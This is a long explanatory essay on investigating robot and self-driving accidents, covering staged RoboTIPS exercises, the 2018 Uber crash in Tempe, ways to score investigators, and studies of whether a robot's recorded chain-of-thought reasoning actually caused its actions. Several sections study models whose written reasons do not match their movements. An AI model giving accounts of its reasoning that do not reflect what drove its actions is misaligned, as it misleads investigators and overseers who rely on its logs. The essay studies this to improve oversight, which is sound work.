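The recorded motor temperatures dropped suddenly to zero. A motor that loses power cools gradually, so the zeros were not real temperatures and probably stood for missing readings. The data travelled over Bluetooth from a microcontroller in the exoskeleton to a laptop, which wrote the file. If the microcontroller lost power along with the motors, it could not have sent anything, so the laptop's software must have filled in the zeros. The software might have done the same if the Bluetooth connection had dropped.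 If the microcontroller had its own battery, it could have sent zeros for sensors that had lost power, but a loose connector might also have produced zeros.

Testimony helped separate these possibilities. Paul said that the exoskeleton had stopped responding, and the paramedic could not move Paul's arm because it was stiff. A dropped Bluetooth link would explain the zeros but not the stiff arm. Together, the zeros and the testimony are good evidence of a power loss, though a crash of the control software might also have frozen the arm and stopped the data. The investigators were right partly because the true cause was also the most likely one.

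Investigators could not use a heartbeat sent from the exoskeleton over the same Bluetooth link to distinguish a power failure from a link failure, because it would stop in either case. A recorder mounted on the exoskeleton, with its own battery, could log the supply voltage directly. Its heartbeat would show that the recorder was still working when the voltage fell.

### The project's other accidents

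The exoskeleton accident was the third scenario from RoboTIPS, a British research project on responsible robotics. In the first, Rose, whose assistant was a Pepper humanoid robot, had a fall. *Our first mock social robot accident and investigation* (Winfield, 2022) describes the April 2022 pilot of that scenario. Two researchers from Oxford investigated, and correctly worked out the robot's role from the recorder's data and from testimony that was not always reliable. When the team staged the accident again in July 2022, experts in accident investigation and robot safety also identified the robot's role correctly.

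In June 2023, RoboTIPS ran an investigation about a girl who had become attached to a toy robot dog. A software virus had changed the dog's behaviour. The team did not act out the accident, partly because it involved psychological harm to a child. Investigators used testimony and recorder data to determine why the dog had misbehaved.

All four investigations reportedly succeeded on the main question about the robot, but four is too few to support a strong conclusion. Even if they were comparable, a method that worked only 47% of the time would succeed four times in a row in about one case in twenty. More importantly, no second team investigated the same accidents without the recorder's data, so nobody knows how much the data helped. Pepper's investigators might have identified the failed alarm from the interviews alone.

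The investigators also had unusual advantages. Carl Macrae, who led the exoskeleton investigation, is an authority on accident investigation and a co-author of Winfield and colleagues' proposed framework for investigating robot accidents. A co-author of the exoskeleton paper played the manufacturer's expert. A labour inspector who has never seen such a recorder could find the task harder. Even Macrae and his colleague had trouble interpreting the data, and asked for a tool to plot or animate it.

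The reporting is also uneven. RoboTIPS announced in 2022 that a full account of the July exercise would appear soon, but no title in the project's *publications and useful links* matches it. Winfield's blog post *A simulated upper body exoskeleton accident and investigation* (2024) says that the investigators deduced what happened in the exoskeleton accident "with reasonable accuracy", but that description can't be compared with the result of another test.

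### Narration against raw data

Researchers can collect many more answers by showing people recordings of a robot's failures. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024) did this in *I Can Tell What I Am Doing* to test RONAR, a system that turns a robot's data into a written narration. RONAR summarises the camera images, the positions of the robot's parts and the progress of its plan. A language model, GPT-4o in these experiments, then writes an account of what the robot is doing.

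The researchers chose four recordings of a one-armed mobile robot trying to put a dirty cup in a sink, each with one failure. Two failures occurred during navigation, one during manipulation and one during object detection. The 24 participants viewed the recordings through four interfaces.

| Interface | What participants could see |
|---|---|
| Video | The robot's camera video |
| Video and raw data | The video, with line plots of all joint and base readings |
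| Key frames | The video, selected frames and the robot's current step in the task |
| RONAR | The same as key frames, plus the narration |

Each participant saw every failure once and used every interface once. The 24 participants covered all 24 ways of pairing failures with interfaces, so six people saw each failure through each interface. For each failure, participants first typed the time it happened, and their answer counted as correct if it fell within a set tolerance of the true time. They then learned the true time and wrote one or two sentences explaining the failure. Three robotics experts marked the explanations independently. A supervisor timed both tasks with a stopwatch.

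Wang and colleagues report that participants were much faster with RONAR than with video alone. Its effect on accuracy is less clear, because they first write that RONAR's interface outperformed the others on both accuracy and speed, and shortly afterwards that its accuracy was similar to that of video.

Participants with all the raw sensor data were also no more accurate than those with only the video, either at finding the failure or at explaining it. One of the failures suggests why. The robot could not drive on because its extended arm had hit a chair, but the camera image did not show this. Most participants thought that the robot could not locate the sink. The joint readings included the arm's extension, but a participant would have had to pick out that line among the plots, recognise that the value mattered and infer an obstacle from it. Few participants knew this model of robot. The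 narration mentioned the slightly extended arm and a possible obstruction.

The raw data did contain useful information. In a separate test without human participants, GPT-4o explained failures 19% better with the joint and planning data than with images alone. But it did better when RONAR summarised each kind of data first than when it received everything raw. Both people and a language model had trouble finding the answer among the extra fields, although in theory adding fields to a log never makes a question harder to answer.

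The study was too small to rule out a moderate benefit from raw data. Each interface received 24 answers per task, so an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The raw-data interface also didn't show which step of the task the robot was on, and that information may have been more useful than another plot. The participants were mostly young, highly educated volunteers judging short recordings in which they knew that something had gone wrong. A trained investigator with a week to study the plots might well have learned more from them.

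Summaries can miss the failure an investigator is looking for. At the setting it used, RONAR kept about 30 frames per recording, out of an average of 1,018, and only 62% of failures fell within 1.5 seconds of a kept frame.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the road was dry and had street lighting, and Uber's automated driving system was controlling the vehicle, a modified Volvo, with an operator in the driver's seat.

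The vehicle's data showed that its sensors had detected her nearly six seconds before impact, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian, according to the NTSB findings quoted in Streetsblog (2019). It labelled her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. *Blind Spot*, a short account of the crash, explains that the software reset its tracking whenever the label changed. Although she was walking steadily across the road, the software treated her each time as a new object with no history of movement, so it could not predict that she would enter the car's path.

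According to the same account, Herzberg was partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact. The software treated her as a stationary object and planned to steer around her. It then reclassified her as a moving bicycle on a collision course and abandoned the plan. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was about 21 metres from the point of impact, travelling at 40 miles an hour. The system alerted the operator a second later.

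This is a much better record than the 11 parameters from USAir flight 427. It covers the software's intermediate conclusions as well as the vehicle's movements, and lets an investigator explain one failure (no predicted path) by another (the changing labels). But the labels don't show what in the sensor readings made the software switch between "vehicle" and "bicycle". An engineer would need a counterfactual replay of the perception software to find that out.

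Some of the causes lay in decisions people had made long before the crash. The NTSB found that the system's design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians. A log from one night can show that the software failed to recognise one jaywalking pedestrian, but investigators need to see the design to establish that the omission was general. *Blind Spot* adds that Uber's developers had disabled the system's emergency steering and braking because these behaved erratically. Fortune (2019) reports that the operator was watching a video on a mobile device, and that Uber had recently gone from two operators per car to one.

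Uber also told the NTSB that its newer software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The crash data alone cannot confirm this, because the car was running an older version. An independent engineer could test the claim by replaying the recorded sensor data through both versions.

Staff from Uber and Volvo worked alongside the NTSB's investigators in the group that produced the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. The companies' staff probably made the data much easier to interpret, and the exoskeleton investigators had wanted the same kind of specialist help. But Uber had an interest in the result, and a private claimant in a smaller accident might get no such help from a manufacturer.

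Tempe shows how useful a detailed log can be, but without ground truth it can't supply a score for the investigators.

### Scoring the investigators

Where there is a known answer, accuracy is the obvious thing to measure, but accidents often have several causes and investigators may find only some of them. Winfield and colleagues recommend why-because analysis, in which investigators draw a graph linking each event to its causes. They check each link with a counterfactual test: would the later event still have happened without the earlier one? An examiner could compare the causes in the investigators' graph with those in the script:

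*recall* = (true causes found) ÷ (causes in the script)

*precision* = (true causes found) ÷ (causes named)

In the fictional investigation of Rose's fall, the graph shows four ways the robot might have raised the alarm, all of which failed. Rose was too far away for the robot to hear her, disinfectant had damaged its sensors, its wireless connection had failed, and she was not wearing her alarm bracelet. If a team named the sensors and the connection but missed the other two, and also blamed a flat battery, its recall would be 0.5 and its precision 0.67.

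The robot had no connection, so it could not have raised the alarm even with perfect sensors. The damaged sensors therefore fail the counterfactual test. But they were a real defect, and the investigators rightly advised against disinfecting the robot. The examiner should decide in advance whether to count such a cause.

Time is easier to measure than accuracy but means little without it, since a person who accepts the first plausible explanation will finish early. The exoskeleton investigators had a single day, whereas real investigations take weeks or months. A log that is slow to read could do badly in a short test and still be the best one for a long investigation.

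Confidence matters because courts and manufacturers act on it. If investigators state it as a probability, an examiner can use the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between each stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the conclusion was right and 0 if it was wrong:

*Brier score* = average of (*p* − *o*)²

A lower score is better. An investigator who is 90% sure of a power loss adds 0.01 to the sum if right and 0.81 if wrong. Because the exoskeleton investigators reported only "low" and "high" confidence, for two accidents, one of which had no answer key, nobody could tell whether their confidence was justified.

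An examiner can measure agreement between investigators without knowing the true cause, so this is the only one of these measures that would also work for real accidents. Some agreement arises by chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

*κ* = (*observed agreement* − *chance agreement*) ÷ (1 − *chance agreement*)

Suppose two investigators independently examine 20 robot stops, and each blames a worker's presence for 16 and a fault for four. If they agree on 16 of the 20, the observed agreement is 0.80. The agreement expected by chance is 0.68, so kappa is only about 0.38. Measuring agreement requires investigators who work separately, but the two in Bristol worked as a team.

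Agreement can also be high when everyone is wrong. Most participants who saw RONAR's robot catch its arm on a chair wrongly agreed that it could not find the sink. A misleading log would probably produce more agreement than a sparse one, because it would lead everyone to the same mistake.

All these measures take a lot of work to collect, because each staged accident needs several volunteers, a safety assessment, ethical approval and at least a day. An investigator who has learned the answer can't investigate the same accident again, and Winfield withheld the pilot's findings from his blog in case future volunteers read them. The acting also varies between performances. Winfield and colleagues accept that their method isn't strictly repeatable but say the same is true of any experiment with real robots and real people.

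That answer is fair for the accident but less so for the investigation. A team could stage an accident once, record it and give the same data and filmed interviews to 50 pairs of investigators, but the investigators could then no longer ask their own questions. Webb, Dumitru and colleagues (2021), in *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics*, describe a partial remedy, an online interview in which a participant plays a witness to a robot accident. Witnesses briefed from the same script could answer each pair's questions live, though less consistently than a recording.

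Investigators' conclusions may also depend on the order in which they see the evidence. The pair in Bristol interviewed witnesses first, and afterwards said they would have asked more pointed questions if they had read the data first. They warned, though, that a data log can be persuasive but misleading because it covers only part of what happened. An experiment could test the effect of order by giving half the teams the log first.

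### Whether log scores predict success

A program can score a log in seconds, so it would save a lot of money if the score predicted how well investigators would do. It might, because investigators cannot use data that nobody recorded. A more complete log should therefore let them answer more questions. In Bristol, for example, the missing muscle readings lowered the investigators' confidence. In Tempe, the late reaction would have been much harder to explain if the log had left out the changing labels.

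Other evidence from the same studies points the other way. The additional sensor data didn't measurably help RONAR's participants. When the exoskeleton lost power, its recorder contained zeros in place of readings, and a program that checked only for empty fields would have accepted the record as complete. Neither research team calculated a log score, so all of this evidence is indirect. I think a low score is a good sign that investigators will fail, but a high score is only weak evidence that they will succeed.

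An experiment could settle the question. Engineers would plant known faults in a simulated or staged robot, and include several incidents in which the obvious cause is wrong, such as a watchdog stopping the robot while a worker is in view. Investigators with no connection to the log's designers would each examine eight incidents, seeing each one only once, with one of four kinds of log:

| Log | Contents | TRACE's decision reconstructability |
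|---|---|---|
| A | Sensor readings, detections and commands | 0 |
| B | The same, plus the rejected alternatives and the true reason | 1 |
| C | The same fields as B, but with a false reason in some incidents | 1 |
| D | The same as B, plus a written summary | 1 |

Some incidents should have no witnesses, because testimony could affect the result. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) describes such a case, the "Molly problem", in which an unoccupied self-driving vehicle hits a girl crossing the road alone and nobody sees it. Investigators would depend almost entirely on the vehicle's data and the physical traces.

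To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 50% to 70%, the experimenters would need about 93 answers for each kind of log, or 372 in all. If each investigator examined eight incidents, they would need roughly 47 investigators, about twice as many as took part in the RONAR study. The exact number would depend on how much investigators differ in skill.

If investigators did better with log B than with log A, log B's higher score would have predicted a real benefit. If they did better still with log D, manufacturers would have reason to spend money on presenting their data as well as recording it. The comparison between B and C matters most for safety, because they have identical scores. Investigators might even do worse with log C than with log A, if a false reason led them away from a cause they would otherwise have found.

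## Whether the recorded reason caused the action

A log can contain a false reason and still get a perfect reconstructability score from TRACE. Researchers disagree about how much an investigator can infer from a reason that the robot's software recorded when the decision was made.

Some people treat the recorded reason as evidence of what caused the action. The software wrote it before the accident, so it can't be an excuse invented afterwards. Trinh, Azam and colleagues also point out in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) that when a robot writes out its reasoning before it moves, that text is part of the input the network uses to compute the movement.

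Others think the recorded reason may not affect the action, because the network also receives the camera images and could compute the movement from those alone. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports that removing the written reasoning from driving models changed their planning scores only slightly, while removing information about the vehicle's own state and route caused large drops. It hypothesizes that the reasoning is "an ancillary byproduct" of training.

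### Two kinds of robot, two kinds of reason

Both sides can be right, depending on how the robot decides. Suppose the warehouse robot's planner gives every possible action a penalty, equal to 100 times the collision risk plus the delay in seconds, and chooses the action with the lowest penalty. Continuing has a risk of 0.70 and no delay, so its penalty is 70. Slowing down has a risk of 0.30 and a delay of 5 seconds, so its penalty is 35. Stopping has a risk of 0.02 and a delay of 20 seconds, so its penalty is 22, and the robot stops.

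If the log contains these numbers, it contains the terms the planner used in its calculation. An engineer can repeat that calculation and confirm that stopping had the lowest cost. They can also work out that, with the other costs unchanged, the robot would have continued if the risk of continuing had been below 0.22.

The logger has to copy the values the planner used, because a separate routine that recalculated them might get different ones. Even then, if a neural network supplied the risk of 0.70, the log shows why the planner stopped but not why the network's estimate was so high.

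A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Some of these models write a chain of thought before producing the movements. In an example from Trinh and colleagues, a robot arm has to turn on a stove. The model writes that the stove is on the table, the arm is near it and the immediate goal is to rotate the knob. It then produces the next ten small movements. No formula connects the sentence about the knob to those movements, so an engineer can't check the reason by calculation.

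### Useful reasoning and faithful reasoning

Developers usually justify this kind of reasoning by showing that it improves performance. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls this property functionality and distinguishes it from faithfulness to the process that produced the action. Reasoning can have either property without the other. Learning to describe traffic might improve a network's vision, and therefore its driving, even if the descriptions it writes have no effect on its actions. Another model might accurately report that it is swerving to avoid a shadow, which would be a faithful explanation that doesn't improve its driving.

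A drop in crashes after developers add reasoning is evidence that the robot works better, but not that its recorded reasons caused its actions. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) similarly argues that comparing models trained with and without reasoning can't distinguish reasoning that causes decisions from reasoning that merely accompanies them, because the reasoning and the decisions came from the same training.

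Foutter and colleagues define faithfulness for a driving model that produces its output in a fixed order:

*camera image → scene description → justification → manoeuvre → trajectory*

The manoeuvre is a pair of labels such as "yield" and "lane keeping", and the trajectory is 24 points covering the next six seconds. The model is *mechanistically faithful* if each stage affects the trajectory only through the stages after it. If someone changes "lane keeping" to "turn right", the vehicle must turn right, and the image must not restore the original path by bypassing the changed label.

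Requiring the model to compute its trajectory from the recorded text alone would be too strict. A label such as "turn right" doesn't contain the position of the kerb, so the model also needs the image to steer. For an investigator, it is enough that the text determined which manoeuvre the vehicle made, even if the image supplied the details.

Foutter and colleagues first examined whether better driving goes with better reasoning. They compared two versions of Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo on 200 samples, one trained on annotated demonstrations and the other also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. An annotator judged whether the two versions' explanations differed and whether each fitted the scene, and the researchers recorded which version's trajectory was closer to the expert driver's.

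The second version reduced sideways error most reliably where its reasoning was also better. But it also reduced the error in cases where neither explanation fitted the scene or where the annotator preferred the first version's explanation. The researchers call the link weak and inconclusive. A sample of 200 spread over six categories was very unlikely to give a conclusive result, and even a strong correlation would not have shown that better reasoning caused the improvement.

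### Five consistency checks

Overwriting text during training is impractical, so Foutter and colleagues instead used five checks of whether the parts of the output agree. A trace passes only if it passes all five. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge each check and compared its judgments with those of four people on 100 traces. They then trained a smaller model, Pinocchio, on 40,000 records with Gemini's judgments, and used it to reward a driving model for consistent output. The last two columns give the share of German test scenes that passed before and after the driving model was trained with these rewards.

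| Check | Gemini's agreement with the human majority | Pinocchio's balanced accuracy | Passed before | Passed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and scene description | 87% | 81% | 48.0% | 69.2% |
| Scene description and justification | 87% | 78% | 68.5% | 86.4% |
| Justification and manoeuvre | 95% | 94% | 95.1% | 97.3% |
| Manoeuvre and trajectory | 88% | 88% | 60.1% | 82.5% |
| Justification and trajectory | 88% | 90% | 43.2% | 71.1% |

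Before the extra training, the justification almost always matched the manoeuvre label, but it matched the trajectory less than half the time. An investigator who compared only the justification and the label would have missed the discrepancy with the vehicle's movement.

By definition, the second check should establish whether the justification follows from the scene description, but Gemini's instructions were to compare the justification with the camera image and disregard the description. A justification unrelated to the description could therefore pass.

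The researchers trained the driving model on about 100,000 scenarios with several rewards. They tested the results on about 20,000 scenarios from Germany and 15,000 from the United States. The trajectory error is the average distance in metres between the predicted points and the expert's.

| Reward in further training | Error, Germany | Consistent, Germany | Error, US | Consistent, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
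| None (demonstrations only) | 6.12 | 27.7% | 5.48 | 31.8% |
| Small trajectory error | 4.17 | 43.4% | 3.75 | 47.4% |
| Match with the expert's reasoning, scored by a general-purpose model | 4.28 | 57.5% | 3.80 | 62.4% |
| Reasoning that makes the model's own trajectory more probable | 5.55 | 25.0% | 5.32 | 24.7% |
| Trajectory more probable under its own reasoning than under reasoning for another manoeuvre | 4.20 | 43.9% | 3.73 | 48.9% |
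| Small trajectory error plus Pinocchio's consistency score | 4.32 | 61.4% | 3.86 | 64.8% |

In Germany, the Pinocchio-trained model was 3.9 percentage points more consistent than the next best, and its trajectory error was about 4% larger than that of the model rewarded for trajectory alone. Part of the gain may reflect Gemini's preferences, because Gemini produced the verdicts used to train Pinocchio and also scored the final test.

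The fifth row is more revealing about causes because its reward directly encourages the model to make its trajectory depend on its reasoning. Yet consistency was almost the same as with the trajectory reward alone. Either the training failed to create the dependence or the consistency checks could not detect it. Foutter and colleagues accept that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for their kind of faithfulness. A model could compute its trajectory entirely from the image and still write a matching explanation.

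In their last test, they used Gemini to add a hazard, such as a fire or a fallen cyclist, to 66 images of German roads, and then to judge whether each model's reasoning and trajectory responded properly. The Pinocchio-trained model's reasoning did so in 18.2% of scenes and its trajectory in 31.8%, but the two were consistent with each other and the hazard in only 7.6%. For Alpamayo 1.5, the figures were 16.9%, 15.4% and 4.6%. The third figure was 4.5% for both the model trained on trajectory error and the model trained on the expert's reasoning.

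The paper describes this as a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo, but the percentages correspond to five scenes versus three. The individual failures are more informative than the ratio. In one scene with an added cyclist, the plan in Alpamayo's text included yielding, but its trajectory involved steering without slowing down.

Adding a cyclist to the image changes the input used to generate both the text and the trajectory. If both change, the cyclist influenced both, but the text may still have had no influence on the trajectory. Testing for that influence requires changing the text while keeping the image the same.

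### Stopping the reasoning early

One way to change the text is to cut it short. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, did this with a robot arm whose model writes several reasoning steps before each action, including a plan, a sub-task and the visible objects. They let the model complete the first *i* steps, forced it to act at once, and compared that action *Aᵢ* with the action *A* it chose after all its reasoning:

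*AFᵢ* = ‖*Aᵢ* − *A*‖₁

The double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences between the actions' components. Duan and colleagues call this score action faithfulness and interpret a larger distance as greater faithfulness. Suppose the warehouse robot wrote three steps before each command, which consisted of a forward speed in metres per second and a turning rate in radians per second.

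| Text completed before the forced command | Speed | Turning rate | Distance from the final command |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| "A worker is ahead" | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| The same, plus "The worker is stepping into the aisle" | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| The same, plus "Stop" | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

After the first step the distance is still 1.1, because the robot would have driven on at 1.0 metres per second with a slight turn. The final command therefore depended on text the model had not yet written. Most of the change came at the second step, when the distance fell by 0.8. The exact values depend on the units, because the distance adds a speed to a turning rate.

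A large distance does not show that the text is true, because the calculation only compares commands with one another and doesn't check the text against what was in the aisle. If the model had mistaken a reflection for a worker, it could have written the same three sentences and produced the same four commands, and the scores would have been identical.

When the model had to act before writing any reasoning, its action was already close to the final one. Duan and colleagues think this is probably because they built on an earlier model that acted without reasoning. But their own training always included every reasoning step, so the model was never trained to act on partial reasoning. When its reasoning was cut off partway, some of the larger distances from the final action may therefore come from the unfamiliar interruption rather than the missing content.

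*Fast ECoT* also makes it harder to match recorded reasoning to actions. Designed mainly for speed, it generates all the reasoning steps in parallel, using text from the previous cycle, which reduced the time per action in simulation from 5.0 seconds to 2.2. A second version, which acts without waiting for the reasoning to finish, took 0.7 seconds and generally scored lower for action faithfulness. In both versions, the text written in a given cycle may differ from the text that influenced that cycle's action. An investigator who matched text to actions by timestamp could attribute a movement to a sentence the model had not yet written, so the log has to store the text that was in the model's input for each action.

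### Rewriting the reasoning

Replacing a sentence with a different one is a more direct test. Trinh and colleagues did this with DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes new reasoning before every ten movements of a simulated arm. They used ten tabletop tasks set in the same scene, so the model could identify each task only from language. With its normal instruction and reasoning, the model succeeded in 97.3% of attempts. When they replaced the object names in the reasoning, such as changing "stove" to "cream cheese box", success fell to 76.5%.

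The researchers also changed the object names in the instruction. The model then wrote reasoning about the wrong object, and success fell to 11.5%. Finally, they kept the wrong instruction but inserted the reasoning the model would have written for the correct one. Success rose to 59.3%, and all ten tasks improved. The images and instruction had not changed, so the inserted reasoning must have directed the arm towards the right goal.

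This is strong evidence that the text can cause the action, but not that it is the only cause. Trinh and colleagues predicted that correct reasoning would bring the success rate to within 5–15 percentage points of normal, but it remained 38.0 points below. The text also mattered less where the task was easier to infer from the scene. In three other sets of tasks, replacing the object names in the reasoning reduced success by only 3.2 to 6.2 points.

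Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, tested the same model and found much less connection between its reasoning and its movements. For every piece of reasoning that expressed an intention to grasp or release something, they measured how far the gripper's fingers opened or closed during the movements that followed. The fingers moved as intended in 9.0% of cases and the opposite way in 14.9%. In the other 76.1%, they moved no more than 2 millimetres.

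The researchers then replaced the reasoning in 100 attempts. The model succeeded in 86% with its own text, 89% with correct text, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text at all. When they reversed the stated action, for example from "grasp" to "release", it also succeeded in 91%. None of these differences was statistically significant. The edits changed 19–27% of the gripper commands, but in no consistent direction. Gibberish changed more commands than reversing the action. The text therefore affected the movements, but not through its meaning.

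The two sets of results are compatible. The second study's margin of error was about 10 points, which could hide an effect as small as the one Trinh's group found in its three other sets of tasks. The edits also differed. An object's name can direct the arm to one thing among several, whereas the timing of the gripper's closing may depend on the network's visual input. So perhaps only some sentences in a chain of thought cause the action.

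Training can strengthen the link between a robot's stated reasoning and its actions, but does not guarantee it. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025), which introduced the model, reports that when the effects of the robot's actions changed, performance dropped by 32.0 points with reasoning learned only from examples and by 31.6 points without any reasoning. The developers therefore also rewarded the model for completing tasks, to tie its reasoning to the results. Karnik and colleagues tested the version with this extra training and still found that most stated intentions had no visible effect on the gripper.

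They found stronger evidence in Alpamayo 1.5 that the written reasoning affected the driving. They used a second model to steer the wording of Alpamayo's reasoning towards correct statements, without altering Alpamayo itself. On 300 difficult simulated drives, the collision rate fell from 15.3% (46 drives) to 10.7% (32 drives). Since they changed only the text, the text must have affected the driving.

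They also report that statements about braking rose from 2,701 to 6,066, and that the total loss of speed after them rose from 8.4 to 24.0 metres per second. If these totals are sums over all the statements, the average loss of speed per statement was only 3 or 4 millimetres per second, so the collision figures are better evidence.

Alpamayo 1.5 is also the model whose text called for yielding to the cyclist but whose trajectory did not slow down. Its reasoning can influence its driving on average without influencing it in the particular case a court has to decide.

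### When the plan matches the outcome

Some researchers use the word "faithfulness" for a different property. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines it as agreement between a robot's written plan and the physical result of its actions. A robot that plans to pick up the soup but picks up the cream cheese fails by this definition, whatever happened inside its network.

One method enforces agreement between a robot's plan and its movements while the robot is running. The model writes a plan and generates up to ten possible sequences of movements. A simulator predicts the result of each, and a vision-language model, GPT-4o, compares the predicted final image with the plan. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes. The success rate was 94–97% on familiar simulated tasks. With a changed background and camera angle, it was 45%, more than 17 percentage points above the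 next best method.

This is a useful safeguard, particularly because most of the base model's failures came from its movements rather than its plans. The method can't help if all ten sequences are bad or if GPT-4o misjudges the image. A physical robot would also need a good enough simulation of its surroundings.

But a high rate of agreement is weak evidence of how the network chose its movements. Suppose the plan was to pick up the soup, but the network ignored it and reached for the soup or the cream cheese at random. The chance that at least one of ten sequences would pick up the soup is 1 − (½)¹⁰, or 99.9%. After filtering, the robot would almost always do what its plan described, but only because GPT-4o chose a sequence that matched the plan. An investigator would therefore need the rejected sequences and GPT-4o's verdicts as well as the plan.

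A recorded reason can also be the true cause of a movement whose outcome doesn't match the plan, as when the plan directs the arm to the soup and the can slips from the gripper. An outcome can match the plan even though the recorded reason is false. If the warehouse robot's text reads "stop for the worker" and a watchdog cuts the motors at that moment, the robot stops as planned, but the watchdog caused the stop.

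### What an unreliable reason is worth

An investigator can use a recorded reason without assuming that it is true. It provides a specific hypothesis to test and can help locate a failure. If the text mentioned the cyclist but the vehicle did not slow down, the network had detected the cyclist in the image, so the investigator can focus on what happened between recognition and movement.

A recorded reason is stronger evidence if the software rarely records it when something else caused the action. Suppose a worker and a fault are equally likely to have caused a stop, and the software records the worker as the reason for 95% of the stops a worker causes. If it also does this for 20% of the stops a fault causes, that record raises the probability that the worker was the cause from 50% to 83%. If it records any worker in view as the reason, and does so for 90% of the stops a fault causes, the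 probability rises only to 51%. Engineers could estimate these rates by planting faults in a test robot. Without these estimates, an investigator may give a fluent explanation far too much weight.

To show that a particular reason caused a particular action, an engineer has to combine counterfactual replay with edits to the reasoning text, which requires the original network, images, instruction and reasoning. The engineer should first reinsert the original text unchanged and check that the robot does the same thing, because inserting text can itself change the action. When Trinh and colleagues did this at one moment of one task, the first movement changed by up to 0.024, about a quarter of its largest translation component.

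The engineer then runs the decision with every combination of image and text. For a warehouse robot that stopped after writing "worker ahead", the possible results include these four patterns.

| Image and text | Text decides | Image decides | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker in image; "worker ahead" | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Worker in image; "aisle clear" | Continue | Stop | Stop | Continue |
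| Worker removed; "worker ahead" | Stop | Continue | Stop | Continue |
| Worker removed; "aisle clear" | Continue | Continue | Continue | Continue |

The test also needs two controls: rewording the reason without changing its meaning, and making an equally long edit to an irrelevant sentence. Neither should change the action. If either does, the network is reacting to the wording and not to the reason. Even with these controls, a network that has rarely received text that contradicts its images may behave unusually in the second and third runs. As with any replay, the runs also can't rule out that a watchdog stopped the robot first.

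If the robot's action depends on the image and not on the recorded sentence, the sentence did not cause the action, but it may still describe the cause accurately. The robot stopped when the worker was in the image and continued when the worker was gone, so the worker did cause the stop. For many accidents, that is what the investigator wants to know. A developer who hopes to prevent the next accident by correcting the robot's reasoning has more need to know whether the sentence affected the action.

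## Scoring an explanation when the true reason is unknown

An engineer can find out what caused one stop by rerunning it with every combination of image and text. A manufacturer choosing between two explanation methods has to compare thousands of explanations, so it needs a score that a program can calculate. Nobody has a list of the right reasons for a neural network's decisions, so the score can't be the share of explanations that give the right reason.

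### Human labels

Researchers often have people mark the reference answer that explanations are scored against. For example, an annotator outlines the worker in the camera image from the moment a warehouse robot stopped, and an explanation scores well if it highlights the same area. The outline shows what should have made the robot stop, which may differ from what did. If the network had reacted to the worker's shadow, an explanation that correctly highlighted the shadow would score lower than one that wrongly highlighted the worker.

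In *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) argued that, strictly speaking, nobody can annotate the true explanation of a network's output. Some researchers had tried to avoid this problem by adding an irrelevant object to an image and expecting explanations to give it no importance. Zhang and colleagues objected that this test assumes the network has learned to ignore the object, and that if it hasn't, the test penalises explanations that correctly reveal its reliance on the object.

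*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a simulated robot arm for which human labels would be badly wrong. Its network had learned to pick up salad dressing and put it in a basket. When the researchers removed the dressing, the arm still made the grasping motion where the dressing usually stood. It also followed almost the same path when they replaced the instruction with random letters. An annotator would surely mark the dressing and the words "salad dressing" as the reasons for the grasp, although the arm needed neither.

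Scoring explanations against fixed labels also ignores differences between networks. Suppose one network stops for the shape of a person and another for the colour of a high-visibility vest, and they agree on every image because all the workers wear vests. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, use the term Rashomon set for models like these, which make similar predictions but work differently. They point out that a fixed label rewards the same explanation for both. An investigator would then not learn that the second network might fail to stop for a visitor without a vest, who could be injured.

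There are three main ways to score an explanation without labels. An evaluator can remove inputs and see whether the action changes, check whether the inputs named in the explanation predict the action in other logged cases, or use the explanation to predict what the robot will do in new situations.

### Removing inputs

If the pedestrian made the robot stop, the probability of stopping should fall when the pedestrian is missing from the image, and stay high when the pedestrian is the only thing left in it. Write *p(x)* for the probability that the network gives to its chosen action when the input is *x*, and *E* for the part of the input that the explanation names. Two scores follow:

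*comprehensiveness* = *p(x)* − *p(x* without *E)*

*sufficiency* = *p(x)* − *p(E* alone*)*

Suppose the network gives stopping a probability of 0.90. This falls to 0.30 when the pedestrian is erased, and to 0.85 when only the pedestrian is kept. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, because a lower score means the evidence was closer to being sufficient.

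An evaluator needs both scores. For the scan with both a worker and a reflection, the explanation "the worker" gets a comprehensiveness of 0, because the robot would still stop for the reflection. But its sufficiency is also about 0, which shows that the worker alone was enough to make the robot stop.

An explanation could also score well by highlighting the whole image, since removing everything removes the reason to stop and keeping everything leaves the decision unchanged. Evaluators therefore compare explanations that highlight the same amount of the image. Many robot networks output speeds or positions instead of probabilities. For those, an engineer could measure how much the command changes, as the action faithfulness score does when it cuts a model's reasoning short.

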